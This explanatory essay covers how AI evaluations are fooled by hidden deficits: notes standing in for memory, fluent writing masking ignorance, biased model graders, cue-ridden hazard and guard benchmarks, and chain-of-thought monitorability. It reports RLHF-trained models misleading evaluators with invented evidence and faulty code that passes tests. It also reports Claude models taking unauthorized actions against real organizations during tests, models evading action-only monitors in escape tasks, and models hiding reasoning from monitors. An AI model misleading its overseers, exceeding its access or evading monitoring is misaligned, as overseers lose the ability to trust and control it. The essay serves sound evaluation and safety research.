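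It can also be hard to say which workarounds are legitimate. Written reasoning, for example, uses a model's writing ability to make up for what it can't work out in a single step. The assessment of GPT-5 used a mode that allows this. One could distinguish written reasoning from a database because the model produces its reasoning itself, whereas a separate program maintains the database. But if a developer built the database into the system, users might see no difference.

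Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind take the opposite approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They propose testing ten faculties, including learning and memory, and scoring the whole system with its built-in tools. For memory, they would measure how well the system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. They argue that isolating the model is becoming impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product behaves.

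Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the same model would seem more intelligent with better software around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Also, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search instead. They leave the question of which tools to allow to be decided test by test, but they want the people used for comparison to have the same tools.

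A company that wants to hire out an agent needs to know what the whole system can do. Someone trying to predict where the agent will fail also needs to know which abilities the tools are replacing. An evaluator can report scores both with and without the tools.

Researchers can also measure how much internal memory a tool replaces. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) does this with small simulated agents. It counts memory as externalized when an agent with less internal capacity performs at least as well as one with more. By this standard, a tool can replace some of an agent's internal memory without replacing all of it.

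### A month-long project

An agent might maintain a company's billing software for a month, reading its notes at the start of each day and adding to them at the end. Deleting the notes would erase everything it had learned, but this would only show where it kept the information. People would also do badly if they lost the parts of their brains that store memories.

Some other failures wouldn't settle the question either. If the company changes the format of its customer numbers in the third week, the agent might keep using the old one, but people cling to outdated habits too. Or an attacker might hide a false instruction in an invoice, which the agent then copies into its notes and follows every day afterward. Xu and colleagues warn that automatic notes can turn a brief attack into a lasting one, but they also list poisoned data among the risks of updating weights.

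A better test would involve something the agent didn't think worth recording. For example, the agent might see a payment fail at midnight on its third day, restart the process and write nothing down. Three weeks later, a similar failure occurs. An employee might be reminded of the first failure without having tried to remember it. The agent's notes wouldn't help, because they don't mention the first failure. A complete log of its work would help only if the agent searched it and found the right entry.

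The agent might also have the right note and fail to use it. For example, it may have recorded that the bank rejects payments above a certain amount. If a manager later asks it to combine several invoices without mentioning the bank or a limit, the software may not retrieve the note. A tester could check whether the agent applies the rule without a reminder, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with users' preferences.

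A tester could check whether the agent is becoming more skilled by giving it new combinations of familiar problems in the first week and again in the fourth. An employee would probably improve with practice, but whether the agent does depends on how well it can work out new cases from its notes, which is the quantity *a* in Xu and colleagues' argument.

The two would also differ in cost. If the agent adds 2,000 tokens of notes a day and rereads them all each morning, it reads 58,000 tokens on the thirtieth morning and 870,000 over the month. It can shorten the notes to save money, but it risks discarding a detail it will need.

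If the agent failed these tests, its notes would be a shallow form of compensation that works in predictable conditions but not in others. The dispute would then be about behavior, because people who said the agent had a memory would expect it to handle situations that it can't. The gains measured by Asawa and colleagues suggest that mid-2026 systems were in this position.

If the agent passed all the tests at a reasonable cost, its notes would thoroughly compensate for the missing memory. Whether to call the notes a memory would then be mostly a question of wording. Some practical differences would remain, since a company can inspect a file of notes, copy it to another agent or lose it.

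## Fluent and confident writing in place of knowledge

Fluent, confident writing can hide a lack of knowledge because of how people judge answers. Someone who asks an AI model how to treat a rare disease and can't check the reply will probably judge it by signs that usually go with knowledge in people, such as a clear order, specific details and a confident tone. A model can learn to produce these signs without the knowledge. For example, models have described pictures they were never shown.

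The value of confidence and detail as signs of knowledge depends on how often they appear without it. Suppose half the people who answer a question know the answer. Of those who know it, 90% reply confidently and in detail, compared with 20% of those who don't. Someone who replies this way then has an 82% chance of knowing the answer. If a model replies this way 98% of the time whether or not it knows the answer, the reader learns nothing from these signs, and the probability stays at 50%.

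### Language and thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as when to write "is" and when to write "are". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people.

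"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" warns against two mistaken inferences. The first is that anything good at language must also be good at thinking, which people easily assume because everyone they have talked to could do both. The second is that a model that thinks badly must also be a bad model of language. Some critics dismissed language models this way, although a model can make an elementary mistake of logic in perfect English.

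The distinction between language and thought comes from research on the brain. Certain brain areas respond when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. Their ability to think with almost no language makes it easier to imagine the reverse, fluent language with little thought behind it.

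This evidence comes from people and may not apply to models. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that even if adult brains process language and thought separately, the two may not develop separately, and language may shape thinking. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that nobody designed such a division into models and investigates whether one has arisen anyway. Evaluators can use the distinction without settling that question, because they only need to measure the two abilities separately. Models have become much better at reasoning since Mahowald and colleagues called their functional competence patchy.

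### Training a model to sound right

In 2023 many developers trained small, free models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported results nearly as good as ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built several such imitators for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

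Other measurements showed what the imitators had learned. The last row of the table is for a model with 13 billion parameters.

| Measure | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote in an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Used a list when ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Score on factual questions | 20 | 15 | 31 |

The imitators learned ChatGPT's style but became less accurate on factual questions. In one example, the researchers asked how one method of training AI systems improves on another. Like ChatGPT, the imitator gave an overview, a list of four differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

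Narrow imitation could also improve accuracy. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions of the same kind, the model scored 27. The crowd workers' comparison could not distinguish this improvement from a change of style, because many lacked the expertise or time to check the facts.

Ordinary training may create a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people's judgment. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences and the other on judgments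 of similar answers.

| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, specialized reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness. Evaluators had an error rate of 58.5% on the story questions, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. The trained models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests evaluators ran.

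These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories and the language model received only the beginnings. In about 86–88% of cases, the beginning didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't recognize a correct answer.

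Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two experiments. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

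The dispute is about how often developers train models under such conditions. Both sets of results fit the idea that a grader without the source can reward an argument just because it sounds right. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of predicted approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### A complete explanation of a wrong answer

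An explanation can look sound even when the reasoning in it has gone wrong. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a short irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. Each model answered every version five times. These are the results when the prompt asked for a complete explanation:

| Share of responses | Without the passage | With the passage |
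|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Contained an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer followed from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage lowered accuracy and the quality of the reasoning, but a reader who checked only whether the response was complete and coherent would hardly have noticed. With the passage, 84.6% of responses were coherent and 49.1% were correct, so even if every correct response was coherent, at least 42% of the coherent responses were wrong. Checking the length of the responses would not have helped either, because the passage had no clear effect on how much the models wrote.

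Another AI model graded most of the answers, but it had the correct solutions, and a different grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. The passages' harmful effect was even larger on the answers that a fixed rule could grade. It is unclear whether the passages would also have misled an economist. Most readers can't check this because Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data.

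Models that reason by default fell 11 percentage points from 66.5%, and those without a reasoning mode fell 14 points from 44.3%. Akimitsu concludes from these similar drops that reasoning ability gave no protection. But the reasoning models lost about 17% of their correct answers, while the others lost about 31%. The group without a reasoning mode had only five models, so the comparison is too imprecise to establish whether reasoning ability protects.

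Many products now show users a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, as a series of steps. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that these steps make a model seem to understand, even if they don't describe how it reached its answer. The paper cites a study in which doctors saw AI advice with explanations that contradicted medical facts, and some said that "the model must know something I don't".

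*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tutek and colleagues removed the information in individual reasoning steps from a model's parameters. Some steps mattered for the answer and others did not, but a reader can't tell which from the text. Šekrst compares this to Clever Hans, because a model rewarded for satisfying explanations may only become better at sounding careful.

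Lack and colleagues also worry that people conclude too much from a single success. If a model detects pneumonia well, a doctor may assume that it can diagnose rarer lung diseases too. The researchers call this the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. The inference often works for people because many human skills depend on general abilities. It is less safe for models, some of which could recite definitions they couldn't apply. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, but that is a poor reason to assume a model has an ability nobody has tested.

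### Models as graders

Developers often have one model grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive, but model graders have their own biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bold text or lists. Each grader's preference score is the share of pairs in which it chose the formatted version minus the share in which it chose the plain one. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the grader always chose the formatted version.

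Soumik also measured preference for length, using answers expanded to nearly three times their original length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders, including these five, in *Reliability without Validity*. The last column of the table gives the correlation they found between the difference in length and the grader's choice on ordinary answers.

| Grader | Preference for formatting | Preference for the expanded answer | Correlation with length, ordinary answers |
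|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.003 |

Formatting had a large effect on four of the five graders. To check whether it just made answers easier to read, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four graders chose it 73–97% of the time.

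The results for length seem to conflict. Soumik changed the length while trying to keep the content equally good. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, which could hide a preference for length. A preference for longer answers can also be justified when they are more complete. When Soumik cut answers short, each of the five graders preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Even a grader with no such preferences may be unable to recognize a correct answer. Norman and colleagues compared the graders on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, and JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct. They measured agreement with the labels after correcting for chance:

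κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The graders scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, but between 0.27 and 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. It matched people's preferences about as well as most of the other graders but was much worse at identifying correct answers.

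The best graders did well on both. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875 on JudgeBench and chose the correct answer about 96% of the time. On problems like these, a strong grader can evidently check the content and doesn't need to rely on style. This is less reassuring for questions the grader couldn't answer itself.

### Correcting for style

Soumik tested several ways to improve model graders. The most successful had the grader score each answer on five criteria and reason step by step, then repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order. If the two verdicts differed, the comparison counted as a tie. This raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no statistically significant gain. Because the test measured agreement with human preferences, the gains don't show that the graders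 got better at finding false statements.

Another remedy is to adjust rankings for style. On the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena estimates how much style affects the votes by adding it to the formula that turns votes into scores. With one feature of style, the formula is:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γd)

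Here β_A and β_B are the two models' scores, d is the difference in a feature such as length, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that feature. If the models are equally good but A's longer answers make γd equal to 0.5, A will win 62% of the votes. Without the γd term, the formula would wrongly score A as the better model.

LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, adjusted its model ranking for the length of answers and their use of headings, bold text and lists, and LMArena reports that the ranking changed. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes LMArena's later adjustment for emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

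These adjustments can remove too much, because an answer may be longer for a good reason. They can also remove too little, since correcting for bold text won't reveal a false statement that voters didn't notice. They don't stop developers from tailoring models to the voters, either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on the site and published only selected scores.

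Expert graders may notice errors that others miss. Lack and colleagues describe experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which experienced doctors resisted incorrect AI advice better than members of the public did. But expertise may not be enough when time is short. The people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues were experienced in the programming language and could run the code, yet they were wrong almost half the time after the model was trained with RLHF.

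The most reliable remedy is to ask questions whose answers someone can check. Such questions exposed the imitators' lack of knowledge and separated good graders from poor ones. They are harder to write for open-ended work such as legal advice, but a grader can still check whether a quotation is real or a cited case exists.

### When fluency is informative

There is some evidence, however, that the models that write best usually also know the most. In Akimitsu's experiment, the models that produced more text were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The count of text probably includes hidden reasoning, so the correlation may reflect extra calculation as much as fuller explanations. The crowd workers who overrated ChatGPT's imitators also gave higher ratings to imitators built on larger models, which were more accurate.

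Fluency was a better guide to a model's ability when models differed more in how well they wrote. Mahowald and colleagues compare how models from different periods complete the phrase "The meaning of life is". A model built eight years before GPT-2 wrote an ungrammatical jumble, GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, and GPT-4 wrote a sensible paragraph. Nearly all current models write fluently, so fluency now does little to distinguish them.

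Fluent, confident writing is also a poor guide to which of a model's answers to trust. Akimitsu's irrelevant passage made the same models less accurate, but their explanations stayed almost as coherent. When developers train a model on style or approval, it can write better without knowing more.

A muddled answer is still a reason to doubt a model. But if two models both write well, a user will learn more by asking each of them several questions she can already answer in the same field.

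## What hidden deficits do to safety evaluations

AI companies and governments use test scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release. If a strong ability can hide a missing one, evaluators may overestimate a danger because a model passed a test of hazardous knowledge by using cues in the answer options. They may also underestimate a danger because the model lacks an ability the dangerous task seems to require, even though it could use a search engine or a file of notes instead.

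### A hazard test that models can pass without the questions

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning dangerous biology in the first place. They trained several language models from scratch, one on a full collection of text and the others on versions with most documents related to biological threats removed. They then had to find out whether the models trained on filtered text lacked the knowledge.

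Researchers often measure this with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A flaw in the test makes guessing easy, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for chance. O'Brien and colleagues also showed three other models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends three months before the test came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

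All three models were right on the same 405 questions, or 31.81% of the test. Three models guessing at random would all be right on about one question in 64, or about 20 in total. If each model had kept its actual score but its successes were independent of the others', all three would have been right on only about 180. The models were evidently responding to the same features of the options.

The researchers removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868. Their rule is more cautious than the one for cleaning image benchmarks, which deleted a question if even one model could answer it without seeing the image. Luck accounts for at most about 20 of the 405 deletions. But the rule keeps questions that one or two of the models could guess. The published figures imply that, given only the options, the three models would still score between 27% and 34% on the remaining questions.

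The table shows how O'Brien and colleagues' own models did when they saw the complete questions. The weak filter differs from the strong one in the last phase of training, when it used a second program to check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

| Training text | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
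| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

On the full test, the model with the strong filter kept 54% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score, which makes the filter look like a partial failure. Removing the guessable questions lowered both models' scores but left this share almost unchanged at 53%. With the weak filter, the share fell from 58% to 49%.

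Changing the format made a much bigger difference. In a cloze test, the model is given the question without the options, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusting for their length. The model can't compare the options and pick the one that stands out. The researchers left out 197 questions that don't work in this form. On the rest, the filtered models scored at about chance level, so much of their remaining multiple-choice score probably came from skill at multiple choice.

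Filtering might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions, which would have lowered the filtered models' scores regardless of what they knew. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

The 405 questions still test some biology, though. Filtering lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, which is hard to explain if the cues were only things like length. A model that knows some biology can probably recognize which option states a true fact, whatever the question was.

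In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about biological threats to the training text, expecting the models to know even less. Scores on several tests rose instead. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so they suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting cues. A developer who relied only on the multiple-choice score might conclude that this training had made the models more dangerous, or abandon a filter that worked.

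### Knowledge and refusal

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a multiple-choice test can hide whether this training worked. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on hazard questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models answered each question in its usual multiple-choice form and several more times without the options.

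Without the answer options, Llama refused many of the questions, including some that it refused on most attempts, while Qwen refused far fewer. When given the options and told to answer with a letter, both models almost never refused, and they were right about as often on the questions they had refused before as on the others. They had the knowledge, or could at least recognize the answer, but whether they gave it depended on the format.

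The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. When the question was multiple-choice, Llama chose a letter in layers 15 to 18 of its 32, and no sign of a refusal developed. Without the options, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from around layer 11. Disabling the ten components that contributed most to choosing a letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 77% to 65% and raised the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random components in the same layers had little effect. This is causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but most of the suppressed refusals did not return, and the effect was weaker in Qwen.

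Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice hazard scores mainly measure knowledge and don't test the mechanisms that make a model refuse. The cues that O'Brien and colleagues found also make these scores an imperfect measure of knowledge. A high or low score therefore doesn't show whether the model would help or refuse someone who asked it an ordinary question.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring a model's dangerous abilities separately from its refusals. A company would first test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, then the version with all its safeguards. A model that refuses poorly may be safe to release if it has no dangerous abilities, but its successors may not be if they gain them. If a model has dangerous abilities and refuses reliably, it may be safe behind a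 company's interface but not with its weights published, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

### Tests of safeguards

Some companies run a guard alongside an AI agent. The guard, often another AI model, reads each action before the agent carries it out and blocks it if it looks unsafe. If a guard does well on a benchmark by using accidental cues, the company will overestimate how well the guard protects it.

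Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for such cues in three collections of recorded agent actions. They separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

| Level | What the researchers test | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the labels | Can a crude rule that sees only the cue tell safe examples from unsafe ones? | The benchmark contains a usable cue |
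| Association | Does the guard block more often when the cue is present? | The guard may be using the cue |
| Paired decisions | Does the guard change its decision when only the cue changes? | The guard's decisions depend on the cue |

Crude rules did well at the first level. LinuxArena contains records of agents working on software systems, some honestly and some carrying out attacks. A rule that ranked records by the average length of their commands, treating shorter commands as more suspicious, had an AUC of 0.910, even though it ignored what the commands do.

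AgentDojo-Traj is a collection of 1,220 actions from four kinds of work. The researchers used it to make a table that recorded whether each tool's uses were mostly safe or mostly unsafe. The table's F1 score was 0.901 on new examples from the same kinds of work and 0.495 on a kind of work it hadn't covered. Only 17.3% of the actions used a tool that also appeared in another kind of work, so the table usually had no entry for the tools in the new kind of work.

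TS-Guard, a guard built to flag unsafe actions, had an F1 score of 0.902 on AgentHarm-Traj, but that score reflected the mix of examples as well as the guard's skill. Of the 731 actions, 525 are unsafe, so a rule that calls everything unsafe scores 0.836. The harmful tasks also have about seven recorded actions each, compared with fewer than two for the harmless ones. When the researchers gave every task equal weight, TS-Guard's F1 score fell to 0.719. The guard could still tell safe actions from unsafe ones, since its average accuracy on the two groups rose slightly, from 75.4% to 77.6%.

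None of this proves that a guard uses the same cues. LinuxArena includes suspicion scores from a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6. Among records with commands of similar length, these scores still separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.896, compared with 0.607 for command length, so the monitor was evidently not just measuring length.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a tag in AgentDojo-Traj as the cue for their paired test. AgentDojo's makers put this tag around text from outside sources when they planted an attack in it. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked safe actions 74 percentage points more often when the tag was present, the largest difference among the seven guard setups they compared. The researchers then took 64 tagged actions, half of them safe, and replaced the tag with a differently worded one. Haiku's overall blocking rate fell by 8.33 points. It still blocked every unsafe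 action, but its blocking rate on safe actions fell by about 17 points. Replacing the tools' names with meaningless ones raised the overall rate by 11.46 points.

The new tag still marked the text as coming from an untrusted source, which is a legitimate reason for suspicion, so the experiment measures how much Haiku depended on the tag's wording rather than on its warning. Nobody independently checked that the edits preserved the meaning. GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking rate barely changed in the same experiment, and TS-Guard changed its decision on the reworded tag in 3 of 64 cases. A benchmark cue can therefore mislead one guard and hardly affect another.

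### Arguments from inability

A company can defend the release of a model by arguing that its safeguards work, that the model has no harmful aims, or that it isn't capable enough to do serious damage. The last is an argument from inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, as one of its main claims, that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which would help them cause harm without getting caught.

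METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report.

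An argument from inability needs an upper limit on what a model can do, and tests are much better at setting lower limits. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right instructions or tools. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

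A safety argument that relies on a missing ability also has to account for substitutes for that ability. Suppose a harmful plan takes several weeks and requires both planning and long-term memory, so the chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each. An agent's planning ability exceeds what the plan requires by 3, and its memory falls short by 4. Its chance of success is σ(3) × σ(−4), or 1.7%. If a file of notes makes up the whole memory shortfall, the chance rises to 48%. If the notes make up only half of it, the chance still rises to 11%. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so a test without notes would badly underestimate the risk from the model with notes.

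Anyone making this argument therefore has to show that every practical route to the harm needs the missing faculty, and that no tool available to the model or its user can supply it. To test their own filter this way, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new hazard questions and gave the models a scientific summary containing each answer. The filtered models did well, even though they hadn't learned the material in training. A model that doesn't know something dangerous may still be able to explain it when a search engine finds the right page.

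A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped the models from using the summaries. But this safeguard and every other defense the researchers tried failed when they combined the summaries with further training on dangerous topics.

O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool without the model. Evaluators should therefore measure the danger by how much more the person can do with both than with the tool alone. The model may add little if the pages are easy to find and understand, but it may add a great deal if it can combine information from many sources that the person couldn't interpret.

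### Testing models with their tools

Some evaluators already include tools in their tests. Bowen and colleagues define a "model" to include the software around it, such as a search engine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give models internet access during its cybersecurity tests, with the developer's cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

These tests can themselves cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer routinely allows internet access in its cybersecurity tests. This is safer, but tests without internet access are weaker evidence of how a model will behave when it has that access.

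Evaluators can also be wrong about which tools a model has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 records found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of records that the search had missed, which also involved internet access. Evaluators who argue that a model is harmless because it is offline therefore need to check its connection as well as its instructions.

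Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks an ability also go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

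*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the length of software task a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly the time between July 15 and the publication of METR's review. The argument can fail even sooner if a company gives an existing model a new tool, such as a better memory system, because this doesn't require training a new model.

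### Written reasoning as a substitute

Notes and search make up for limits on what a model remembers, while written reasoning makes up for a limit on how much it can work out internally. An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence when computing each token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from there.

This substitute, written reasoning that AI researchers call a chain of thought, has an advantage for safety because people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutions, recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring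 only a model's actions and final answers.

How much of a model's reasoning an overseer can read depends partly on the model's limits. Suppose a task takes 12 steps, each of which depends on the one before. A model that can do three steps internally has to write down at least three intermediate results. One that can do six has to write down only one, and one that can do all 12 doesn't have to write down any. All three models complete the task, but the more steps a model can do internally, the less it has to write down for an overseer to read.

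OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigates what makes models less dependent on their written reasoning. It measures how well models solve problems without that reasoning. It also measures how well they can control what their reasoning shows, since a model with that control might leave out what a monitor is looking for.

Models solved more without written reasoning when they had a lower perplexity after their initial training on text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

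perplexity = e^(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers have always tried to lower perplexity because it generally makes models more capable. The same progress apparently lets models do more of their reasoning internally.

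Some changes to a model's design had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can control its reasoning may never use that ability to hide anything.

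Other recent evidence supports this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing a strong correlation between low perplexity and ability without written reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that safety researchers had noticed less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI also told models to escape from weak simulated environments while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models got past the monitor more often than earlier ones did, so watching actions cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

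A company might also argue from inability by saying that a model can't plan a complicated attack without writing the plan down, and that its monitors have found no such plan. To support this argument, the company would have to measure how complicated a problem the model can solve when it isn't allowed to reason in writing. It would also have to monitor everywhere else the model can write, such as its notes, code comments and messages to other agents. The measurement would apply only to the model tested.

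Developers may be able to slow the loss of information. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to write reasoning that retains as much information as possible about its eventual output. The method restored much of the lost information in models deliberately made harder to monitor, and it also helped with unaltered models on three benchmarks. But the information is there because training encouraged it, and the task doesn't require it, so an overseer would have to trust that the training still works in situations nobody tested. OpenAI also suggests using a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can match a larger model's results and be easier to monitor.

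### Whether it matters how a model does a dangerous task

One could argue that safety evaluators should ignore all these distinctions. If an AI system helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the harm is the same whether the system worked out the method by reasoning or remembered a published one. On this view, evaluators should give the system its usual tools, test whether it can do the dangerous task, and leave questions about its faculties to psychologists.

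This is right when a system has already produced the harmful outcome. The runs in which Mythos 5 affected real organizations proved that it could do so when it had internet access and lacked its usual safeguards. Showing that the model had relied on recall instead of reasoning would not change the effect on those organizations.

The argument fails when evaluators have to predict what will happen in conditions they haven't tested. Suppose two agents each break into a simulated network in 80% of attempts. One uses a flaw that it remembers from a public report, and the other finds flaws for itself. If one real network in ten still has the published flaw, the first agent will succeed in about 8% of attempts on real networks. The second may still succeed in about 80%, if real networks are as hard to break into as the simulated one.

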